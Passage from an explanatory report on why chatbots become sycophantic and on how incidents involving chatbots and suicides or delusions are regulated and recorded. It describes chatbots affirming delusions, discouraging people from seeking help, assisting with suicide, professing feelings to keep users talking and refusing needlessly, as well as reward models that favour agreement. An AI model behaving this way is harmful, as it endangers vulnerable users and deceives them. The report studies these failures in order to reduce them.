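Some of these behaviours also occur in ordinary conversations. A good tutor restates a student's idea and encourages the student, and either habit would match one of the codes for sycophancy. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes are not unique to delusional conversations, and they advise against using them to identify such conversations. Roine and colleagues say that the mechanisms they describe are present in all conversations with chatbots of this kind.

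Without a comparison group, no one can tell whether a 70% rate of sycophancy is unusual. If the rate in harmless chats were 65%, sycophancy would be almost useless as a warning sign. It could still be dangerous, because its effect depends on what the chatbot agrees with. Praise for a business plan may cost someone money, but when ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg, who was delusional, that his mother was protecting a surveillance device, it gave him a reason to fear her.

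Other behaviours on the list are harmful whoever receives them, such as helping a person plan a suicide or advising a teenager to hide suicidal thoughts from his family. Even a few such replies show a fault, but to judge affirmation, researchers need to know how often chatbots give it and to whom.

Researchers could apply the 28 codes to logs from people who used the same models heavily and came to no harm. Comparing only conversations of the same length would hide any harm that romantic messages do by keeping people talking for longer. The comparison group would also need to have discussed similar subjects, since a novelist writing about a conscious machine will get replies that match the code for sentience. One of the 19 participants, whose early log might have looked much like any other writer's, started out using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a living version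 of one of the characters.

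## Why does training produce these behaviours, and what reduces them?

Chatbots agree with people partly because people reward agreement during training. A developer starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and turns it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. The model usually learns first to imitate examples of good replies. Preference training then makes it more likely to give the kinds of replies that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher.

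### How preference training works

Raters see a prompt with two replies, A and B, and choose the one they prefer. From many such choices, the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give any reply a score, r. The usual formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. If two replies have the same score, the formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that they will choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

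Suppose a reply's total score is its quality plus λ times user approval, where λ sets how much approval counts. This formula doesn't record why a rater preferred a reply. If a user writes that the neighbours are sending coded messages, a reply that gently challenges the idea might score 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for approval, while one that affirms it scores 0.8 and 0.7. The totals are then 1.0 + 0.2λ for the challenging reply and 0.8 + 0.7λ for the affirming one. When λ is more than 0.4, the affirming reply gets the higher total despite its lower quality.

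Training can also turn raters' slight preference into a strong tendency in the model. With λ at 1, the affirming reply leads by only 0.3 points, so raters would choose it 57% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard description of preference training, in which training multiplies the chance of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. A model that started out giving the two replies equally often would give the affirming one 57% of the time with β at 1, and 95% of the time with β at 10.

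Shapira and his co-authors also measured how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. When the researchers then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the rest.

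So preference training can reduce sycophancy when raters reward correction, as they apparently did on most of these questions. But raters can look up a fact much more easily than they can check whether a user's brother really understands him, so they may reward correction less often in personal conversations, which the study didn't test.

Who rates the replies probably matters too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that confirms it. A chatbot's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating, and a user who believes that a printer is spying on them is unlikely to give a thumbs-up to a reply that says it isn't.

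### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI added such ratings to GPT-4o's training in April 2025 and had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example above, this would amount to raising λ.

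OpenAI's new version of the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Automated tests had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the trial users had responded well. The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied heavily on what users liked, and the update had already given that too much weight.

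The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen that something was wrong and changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some versions early. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour or personality problems, even if the trial results looked good.

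The bad update explains few of the deaths. OpenAI released it after Adam Raine's death and Michael Lines's suicide attempt, and withdrew it before the worst of Stein-Erik Soelberg's public chats. The version OpenAI restored was still GPT-4o, the model at issue in most of the lawsuits.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was hard to retire because many people liked the manner that worried its critics. OpenAI restored it for paying customers in August 2025, after some of them said they preferred its conversational style and warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, with only 0.1% of users still choosing it each day. That would be about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to a total of about 800 million.

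Some users protested OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o, which the users' campaign #keep4o (2026) called a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that they objected partly because the newer model had a colder personality. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

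OpenAI said the complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. It was also working to reduce needless refusals and "preachy" replies. These are reasonable goals, and a chatbot can be warm and still correct the user. But someone whose delusion a chatbot has fed may be very unlikely to complain, so a company that listens to its customers will hear more from those who enjoy an agreeable chatbot.

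### Causes other than human ratings

Preference training can't be the only cause, because some sycophancy exists before it begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim about the answer, even the base models shifted towards it, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source.

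The researchers also let each model answer a question, then objected without giving a reason. Base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, including versions trained only to imitate example replies, before any preference training. When the objection named a different answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than persuasion. ChatGPT allegedly did something similar when Alice Carrier objected that hotlines didn't help. The study tested fairly small models on questions with known answers, so its results may not fully apply to ChatGPT.

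Training for role-play is another likely source of these behaviours. Users who ask for a villain don't want one who keeps apologising, so a developer who wants good fiction will reward a model for staying in character. That training may also make the model less likely to drop the character when a user hints at death.

Companion apps have also used feedback from their own users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in experiments that training on feedback from simulated users led to harmful behaviour aimed at particular users. The paper notes that the best-known early cases of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts, those of Jaswant Singh Chail and a Belgian man known as Pierre, happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This suggests a link, but other companies may have optimised for user feedback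 without disclosing it, and two cases can't show that the training caused the replies.

Developers can miss all of this if they mainly test single replies. Anthropic's *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer test conversations, it did so in only 56% of scenarios. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the longer scenarios varied in severity.

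Saved memory may make sycophancy worse. OpenAI has seen this happen in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect. Outside researchers know even less, because their tests often leave memory out. Moore and colleagues warn that *DelusionEval* may therefore underestimate how often some chatbots reinforce delusions in everyday use.

A company that sells subscriptions also has a financial reason to want people to keep coming back, and a chatbot that sends a lonely user to a friend may lose some of that user's time. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its goal was not to hold people's attention, and that it cared more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. Yet its account of the April update lists "usage patterns" among the measures it looks at when it tries out a new model on users. A company can sincerely not aim for longer sessions and still choose, at each launch, the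 version that people use more.

### What to train for instead

The failures in the chat logs suggest fairly specific targets for training, the hardest of which may be disagreeing with a delusion without abandoning the person who holds it. OpenAI has published a sample reply to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply takes the fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a way to calm down, and suggests talking to a doctor or a trusted friend. Soelberg's public chats contain no answer like that. But the sample ends with "Let's keep talking", which could comfort a frightened person or keep them from ringing anyone.

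Newer models can do this even late in a conversation. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, gave five models the history of a simulated delusional conversation and had people rate their next replies. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly, and tended to get worse as the history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well, and the longer history made them intervene more strongly. They often drew on the existing relationship, taking responsibility for earlier mistakes before redirecting the user. A long conversation can therefore help a model that has learned to treat the history as evidence of risk. The study used only one simulated conversation, so the ranking might change with another.

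A chatbot should also stop role-playing when the user is in real danger. If a user role-playing a love story begins to write about joining a character in death, the model should drop the character's voice and ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide. The training examples would need to include ordinary tragic stories as well as real crises disguised as fiction. Otherwise the model would learn to interrupt every sad story, and users would start ignoring the interruptions.

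To encourage outside contact, a chatbot should do more than give a telephone number. In October 2025 OpenAI made supporting users' real-world relationships an explicit aim for ChatGPT, and one of its sample replies tells a user that ChatGPT is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it. A good test would continue past that reply, for example by having the user answer that nobody cares. The model should then help the user think of someone to tell, and it should never advise them to hide a warning sign, as ChatGPT advised Adam Raine to do.

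To judge risk over a whole conversation, a developer could have clinicians or a reward model score the full transcript instead of each reply, based on whether the user ended it more isolated or more convinced of something false. This would be slower and more expensive, and it would be harder to tell which reply caused a bad outcome.

Finally, a chatbot should never claim feelings in order to keep someone talking. Testers can easily check for this by having a simulated user say goodbye and seeing whether the chatbot pleads with them to stay. Companion apps would probably resist a total ban on professing affection, since affection is much of what they sell, but a character can be affectionate in a story and still let the user leave.

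Shapira and colleagues propose a more general correction that subtracts a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. In the worked example with λ at 1, any penalty above 0.3 would make the challenging reply score higher again. They prove that a penalty of the right size is the smallest change that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. The penalty wouldn't remove the deference that Yao and her co-authors found in base models. It also depends on software that can detect agreement and identify false beliefs, which is feasible for trivia but difficult when a user believes their mother is hostile.

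### What the companies' changes achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed results, nearly all from their own tests.

| Change | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5 update of October 2025, against the August version | OpenAI, automated tests | Replies that met its standard rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, 27% to 92% for psychosis and other mental health problems, and 50% to 97% for emotional reliance |
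| OpenAI: the same update, against GPT-4o | Clinicians working with OpenAI | 52% fewer undesired replies for suicide and self-harm, 39% for mental health, 42% for emotional reliance |
| OpenAI: use of context from separate chats, May 2026 | OpenAI | Safe replies improved by 39% in suicide cases and 52% in cases of harm to others |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Appropriate handling of longer suicide conversations rose from 56% to 86% of scenarios |
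| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Half the rate of sycophancy in advice about relationships |

OpenAI also estimated that in real use, replies that fell short of its standard became 65% less common in conversations about suicide and about mental health, and about 80% less common in conversations showing emotional reliance. Only the company can check those estimates. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because people outside the engineering team read more than 1,800 replies. The clinicians found a smaller improvement, but they compared the update with a different model, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other.

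The jump from 27% to 92% probably overstates how much safer the model became. OpenAI explains in a technical addendum that it built the new tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. A different model would probably score higher on questions chosen because the old one failed them, even if it were no safer overall. For the same reason, the 27% score doesn't mean that 73% of ChatGPT's ordinary replies to people with psychosis were bad.

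In Anthropic's hardest test, a newer model continues real conversations that users had shared, some of which older Claude models had handled badly. In conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. In a similar test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic thinks this reflects a trade-off between warmth and pushing back. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus.

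Anthropic later added training data about relationship advice and says the resulting fall in sycophancy in Opus 4.7 extended to other subjects. If so, developers may not need separate training for every kind of delusion.

Outside tests are a better way to judge Google and Character.AI. Google told Axios in August 2026 that Gemini "continues to improve", but gave no figures. Gemini 3 Pro was in the worse group in the test by Nicholls and colleagues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came between the best and worst chatbots in the 2026 simulations by Liao and colleagues. The tests were too different to show whether Gemini had improved. Character.AI's characters did very badly in the Liao simulations, even though the company had already added several safeguards. Its ban on open-ended chats for minors may have protected some teenagers, but a test of the replies can't measure that.

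Outside tests of the other companies' models mostly support the claim of progress, though uneven progress. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4-turbo produced the delusional content being tested for in 32.3% of replies, well below the later GPT-4o's rate, so OpenAI's models got worse before GPT-5.4 improved on both. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing teenagers and found that it offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. In the simulations by Liao and her co-authors, however, 48.3% of conversations with GPT-5.5 still contained at least one reply marked as harmful.

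The largest of these tests came from Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide outright or reinforce delusions, but most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been obvious.

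Transluce also found that good and bad behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge someone to seek support but then write the farewell note, much as ChatGPT did for Sophie Rottenberg. Such a reply is better than the note alone, but developers need to score what the model helped with as well as what it advised.

### Changes to the product around the model

Some measures change which model answers rather than the model itself. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, whichever model the user had picked. The company says such models follow safety rules more consistently. *DelusionEval* gives some reason to doubt this, because setting GPT-5.4 to reason for longer made no clear difference to how often it reinforced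 delusions. But that test compared two settings of one fairly safe model. Moving a user from GPT-4o to a safer model could help much more, as long as the software detects the distress.

OpenAI has also tried to connect warning signs from separate chats. Since May 2026, a specially trained model has written short "safety summaries" when earlier conversations suggest a serious risk. ChatGPT can use these for a limited time, so it may answer a seemingly harmless question more carefully because of what the user wrote last week. In OpenAI's own checks, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a crime writer as a danger in the next conversation too.

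Anthropic runs a classifier on conversations in its Claude app and shows a banner with local helplines when it detects a risk. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions. Neither measure stops a conversation, so showing one unnecessarily does little harm, but a determined user can easily ignore both.

Parental controls work only for linked accounts, and their alerts have proved unreliable in tests. Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers who haven't linked an account or have lied about their age. OpenAI had introduced it in most markets by January 2026. The company was planning a less restricted version of ChatGPT for adults, which would make mistaking a child for an adult more serious.

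Some such mistakes are inevitable. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the software recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 45 of the 900 adults for minors. It would restrict 135 people, a third of them adults, and miss ten children. These numbers are invented, but the company could publish the real ones. Anthropic instead requires users to be at least 18 and closes accounts it confirms belong to minors. That keeps children away from replies meant for adults, but a teenager in crisis might lose the only place where they had mentioned it.

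### What safer replies can cost

A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide can leave someone alone at a dangerous moment. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending a conversation when there was a chance to help may itself be harmful. It would be better for the chatbot to refuse only the dangerous part, such as information about methods, while continuing to talk with the person and encouraging them to contact someone.

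Referrals can also feel like dismissal, especially when the chatbot repeats the same paragraph each time. Some people avoid hotlines because they fear a call will lead to a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay, according to people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted. A chatbot can't promise that this won't happen, but it can ask what worries the person about calling.

Software can also fail writers, researchers and bereaved people by mistaking their work or grief for a crisis. Anthropic's classifier deliberately flags fiction about suicide as well as apparent suicidal thoughts. A novelist can dismiss the banner this triggers and keep writing, whereas a refusal would stop the work. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of clearly harmless requests. Ambiguous requests are harder to judge, and they include the poems and stories that Transluce found models too willing to write.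 Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to count needless refusals as failures alongside harmful replies. This is sensible, because a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise score as the safest.

Experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. If they had rated about half the replies as undesirable, chance would have produced about 50% agreement, and their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been only about 0.42 to 0.54. Liao and her co-authors consulted six experts, two of whom disagreed with the paper's definition of a chatbot taking the place of professional care.

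This disagreement among clinicians limits what preference training can achieve, because a reward model can only learn from the judgements it is given. If clinicians disagree about how soon to mention a hotline, combining their ratings into a single score would hide the disagreement and teach every copy of the chatbot the same answer. Developers could instead record each clinician's rating and reasons. They could then train the chatbot strongly against replies that nearly all the clinicians reject, and study what happens to users before deciding how to train on the rest.

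## How are such incidents reported, and what would a standard report contain?

When someone dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the public usually learns of it from a lawsuit or a journalist. The main American laws on chatbots don't require the company to tell anyone. European law may require it in some cases, though the company has a large say in which ones.

### Would one suicide have to be reported?

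The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, comes closest to a reporting system for these products. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it probably applies to ChatGPT as well as Character.AI.

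From 1 July 2027, each company must also report once a year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the company's protocols. It "shall include only the information listed", so it cannot include deaths, even those the company knows about. If the law had applied in 2025, OpenAI's report could have counted dozens of referrals from Adam Raine's chats, but it would not have recorded his death.

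The number of referrals will also be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 users in crisis, and one detects 9,000 while the other detects 2,000. If each detected user gets one referral, the second company will seem to have far fewer users in crisis. SB 243 requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but as Daily Journal points out, it gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

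New York requires less. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) makes companies take reasonable steps to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, but they don't have to report anything. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so makers of general-purpose assistants could argue that it doesn't apply to them.

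California's law on the most advanced models, *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), does require incident reports, but for much larger disasters. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, with nine dead and about 25 injured, falls below that threshold. The definition also covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from "loss of control" of a model. It would be a strained reading to include a chatbot encouraging suicide under "loss of control", though a lawyer might argue for it.

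Members of the public can also report incidents under SB 53, but they can't read other people's reports, which are exempt from public records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the versions shared with legislators may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The first summary, with anonymised totals, is due in January 2027.

One of the two relevant duties in the EU's AI Act is in Article 73, which requires providers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death, which a provider must report within ten days of learning of the death if it suspects that its system was the cause. The high-risk list mostly covers uses such as hiring, policing and credit, and doesn't include ordinary chatbots, though a therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device might qualify. An amendment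 in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The other duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gives providers ten days to report a death. So OpenAI might have to report the suicide of a ChatGPT user in Europe, but only if it accepts or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Since it denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death, it could take the same view of a similar death in Europe. A small companion app built on another company's model could escape this duty,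 because it falls on the model's provider, who may never hear of the death. Chai, the app in the Belgian case, used an open-source model.

Canada has no such rule yet. Bill C-34, introduced four months after Tumbler Ridge, was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December 2026. MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to turn to amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The bill would make chatbot companies publish digital safety plans. These would have to disclose any criteria a company uses for notifying the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and how many notifications it made (Geist, *Everything All At Once*, 2026). The bill wouldn't require a company to notify the police, though a later review would consider whether to add that duty.

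Canada's Bill C-34 might bring some suicides to light indirectly. According to *Bill C-34* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Torys, companies would have to disclose each report they receive of harmful chatbot behaviour, which includes encouraging suicide, and how they dealt with it. They would therefore have to disclose a parent's complaint about a child's death, but not a death nobody complained about. In *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), DLA Piper expects the law to take years to come fully into force even if it passes quickly.

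| Law | Must the company report one suicide? | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | No; yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| New York companion law | No | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Office of Emergency Services |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if it suspects a causal link, but most chatbots aren't high-risk; duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | National authority |
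| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Yes, if it suspects its model was involved | AI Office |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Only if someone complains to it about the chatbot's behaviour | The public and a new Digital Safety Commission |

### How different registers count the same death

Voluntary registers record some of these incidents, but they count different things. The AI Incident Database groups all news reports about one event under a single entry, so Adam Raine's death counts as one incident. The OECD's monitor can log later articles as new events, so it could count his death once when his parents sued in August 2025 and again when OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in November. The Human Line Project, the support group whose reports Morrin and colleagues analysed, would have a record of his death only if someone who knew him submitted one, and two relatives could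 submit separate reports.

Killings also complicate the totals. Stein-Erik Soelberg's case is one incident with two deaths, and it has led to two lawsuits. A register of incidents would correctly count it once, while a count of deaths or a list of court cases would correctly count it twice.

The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025 to help countries and databases describe incidents in the same way. Its 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, include the date, the type and severity of harm, and the AI system involved. The framework is a good starting point for a chatbot record, but the OECD wrote it for all AI incidents, from car crashes to biased hiring software, so it has no specific fields for what a user disclosed or how the chatbot replied.

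### What drug reporting does without proof of cause

Medicine has long used adverse event reports to record harm that followed the use of a product, before anyone knows the cause. In the United States, patients, relatives and doctors can send these reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and manufacturers must pass on reports of serious, unexpected harm within 15 days. A basic report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a harmful event. Under FDA rules, a company that submits a report isn't admitting that its drug caused the harm.

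The asthma drug montelukast shows how such reporting can work for suicide. The FDA received reports of psychiatric problems, including suicides, among people taking it. A large study of patient records found no increase in risk compared with another asthma treatment. The agency still gave the drug its strongest type of warning in 2020, because it kept receiving reports and many people with mild symptoms could take something else. It didn't have to decide whether the drug had caused any particular death.

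Regulators also search the reports for unusual clusters. A common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares how often one kind of harm appears in reports about one product and in reports about all the others:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here, a is the number of reports about the product that mention the harm, b is the number that don't, and c and d are the same counts for all other products. In an invented example, a register holds 500 reports about one chatbot model, and 50 of them mention that it discouraged the user from seeking help. Of 4,500 reports about other models, 90 mention the same harm. The ratio is 10% divided by 2%, or 5. Regulators often look more closely at a ratio above 2 if there are enough reports.

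This method would suit chatbots because it doesn't require knowing how many people use each model. A model with ten times as many users will probably attract more reports of every kind, which by itself leaves the ratio unchanged. But publicity can distort the ratio. If a famous lawsuit prompted 50 more people to report that the same model had discouraged them from seeking help, the ratio would rise to about 9 even though the model hadn't changed. The method would also miss a fault that every chatbot shared equally, because it only compares one chatbot with the rest.

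Other parts of the drug system are harder to copy. Every tablet of a drug is meant to be the same, whereas a chatbot's replies differ between users and its maker may change the model several times a year. Doctors know what they prescribed, but a coroner may not know that the dead person used a chatbot.

ChatGPT has so many users that thousands would die by suicide each month even if it were harmless, so a duty to report every user's suicide would produce a huge number of mostly uninformative records. It would be more useful to require a report when the company learns of a death or serious attempt from a family, a coroner, the police or a lawsuit, and the recent chats contain signs of risk or a harmful reply. The company should have to report even if it doesn't believe its product was to blame, and the main weakness of the EU's rule is that it requires this belief.

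### What aviation adds

Airlines and regulators learn a great deal from errors that didn't cause a crash, because pilots and mechanics can report them without much fear. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator, and it removes names before sharing reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the regulator generally won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

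Chatbot companies have many near misses, and often only their employees know about them. A reviewer might nearly restore a dangerous account, or a flagged conversation might go unread until the next week. OpenAI employees wanted to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, but their leaders refused. A confidential channel could have let those employees report the refusal to an outside body. SB 53 has a channel for employees' reports, but it mainly covers catastrophic risks, so a report about a single threatening or suicidal user probably wouldn't qualify.

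The United States also separates investigating crashes from deciding who pays for them. The National Transportation Safety Board determines the cause, and lawyers can't use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can use the facts it gathers. A similar body for chatbot deaths could publish its conclusions without deciding a family's lawsuit.

Aviation investigators, however, usually have wreckage, flight recorders and a small number of accidents to investigate, and they can often test whether a part failed. Someone investigating a death involving a chatbot would have the chat log, which is comparable to a flight recorder, but no record of what the person was thinking.

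### A minimum record, filled in for Adam Raine

A useful record could combine fields from several existing schemes. The OECD framework has fields for the event, harm and product. For the user's risk, clinicians already have the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which distinguishes wishing to be dead from active suicidal thoughts, planning, intent and an attempt. Saltz and Leibowicz describe it as a common language for how serious a person's risk is. The list of recurring chatbot behaviours can supply codes for the chatbot's replies.

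The most important addition is a status for each fact, such as "alleged". News summaries tend to turn "the family alleges" into "ChatGPT did", and including a status in each field would make that harder. The entries below are based on the public record of the Raine case, and a court ruling or a fuller log could change many of them.

| Field | Entry | Status and source |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Suicide of a 16-year-old in California, 11 April 2025 | Undisputed |
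| Product and version | ChatGPT, GPT-4o, with saved memory | Alleged by the family; exact version unknown |
| Length of use | Seven months, or about nine; nearly four hours a day by March | Length disputed; daily hours alleged |
| Risk signals shown | Suicidal thoughts, a plan, attempts and a photograph of preparations | Alleged; the complaint quotes the chats |
| Safeguards triggered | 377 messages flagged; dozens of crisis referrals | Flags alleged; number of referrals disputed |
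| Human review before death | None reported | Unknown |
| Replies of concern | Discouraged outside help; claimed a unique bond; gave dangerous information after a disclosure | Alleged; OpenAI says the excerpts lack context |
| Prior risk | Suicidal thoughts since about age 11; medication that may increase them | Thoughts reported by both sides; medication alleged by OpenAI |
| Other influences | Information from other sources; people he tried to tell | Alleged by OpenAI |
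| Log | Transcripts given to the court, partly under seal | Public access undecided in December 2025 |
| Causality grade | Possible | Provisional |

A standard report should include the chatbot's referrals and other good advice as well as the replies that raise concern, because someone reading a log can easily overlook the replies that helped. Two people should code the replies separately, and the report should keep both answers when they differ, because clinicians in the Human Line Project study agreed only moderately on whether a chatbot had encouraged harm.

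Entries marked "unknown" are also useful because they show what information is missing. In Adam's case, one of the most important unknowns is whether any OpenAI employee saw his flagged messages, which the company could presumably answer quickly.

### Grading the cause

The best-known scale for judging whether a drug caused a suspected side effect comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which maintains WHO's global database of such reports. The scale has six grades. *Certain* requires plausible timing, no other explanation, improvement when the patient stops the drug, and, where necessary, a return of the problem when the patient takes it again. *Probable* requires reasonable timing, a reasonable response to stopping the drug, and no likely alternative explanation. *Possible* means the timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain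 the event. *Unlikely* means the timing makes a link improbable and another explanation is plausible. *Conditional* is for cases awaiting more data, and *unassessable* is for cases where the information is inadequate and nobody can add to it.

| Case | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Possible | Timing fits, but so do long-standing suicidal thoughts |
| Joe Ceccanti | Possible | Breakdown followed heavy use, but both crises came soon after he stopped |
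| Woman in *"You're Not Crazy"* | Possible | Relapsed during renewed chatbot use, but also restarted a stimulant and stopped her medication |
| Mathias Habib | Conditional | The decisive replies aren't public |
| Amaurie Lacey | Conditional, or unassessable if the deleted chats are gone | Most of the log is missing |
| Jaswant Singh Chail | Unlikely for the idea of the attack; possible for his resolve | The plan came before Replika |

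The scale is a reasonably good check on exaggeration. Anyone who says that a chatbot certainly caused a suicide would have to explain why none of these cases comes close to meeting the standard. Chail's case also shows why a report should specify what the grade refers to, since a chatbot could have strengthened a plan without suggesting it.

But it fits these cases badly in other ways. A person who has died can't be observed to improve after stopping a product, so a completed suicide can almost never be graded *certain*. And because most people who die by suicide had an earlier illness or crisis, nearly all the cases are graded *possible*. Adam's case therefore gets the same grade as that of a depressed teenager who used ChatGPT for a geometry problem the day before he died.

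The scale also treats the person's illness and the product as rival explanations. In many of these cases, the claim is that the chatbot made an existing illness worse or helped a suicidal person to act, so finding an illness doesn't weaken the claim in the same way. Unlike a drug, a chatbot can also tell a person to keep something secret, but the scale leaves out what the chatbot said, even though this is the best evidence available.

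A record could deal with this by adding a second grade, for how closely the replies were connected to the act:

- 0: nothing of concern in the full log
- 1: the chatbot missed or ignored a clear warning sign
- 2: it reinforced a dangerous belief or discouraged the person from getting help
- 3: it encouraged or assisted the act itself

Based on the family's excerpts, Adam's case would score 3 and the geometry problem 0. Soelberg's public chats would score 2, though the missing logs might raise that. Unlike the causality grade, this score doesn't require guessing what would have happened without the chatbot. It also doesn't measure blame, since a company might be less at fault in a case that scores 3 for a single reply it had tried hard to prevent than in a case that scores 1 but involves hundreds of warnings it ignored.

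### Objections to a public register

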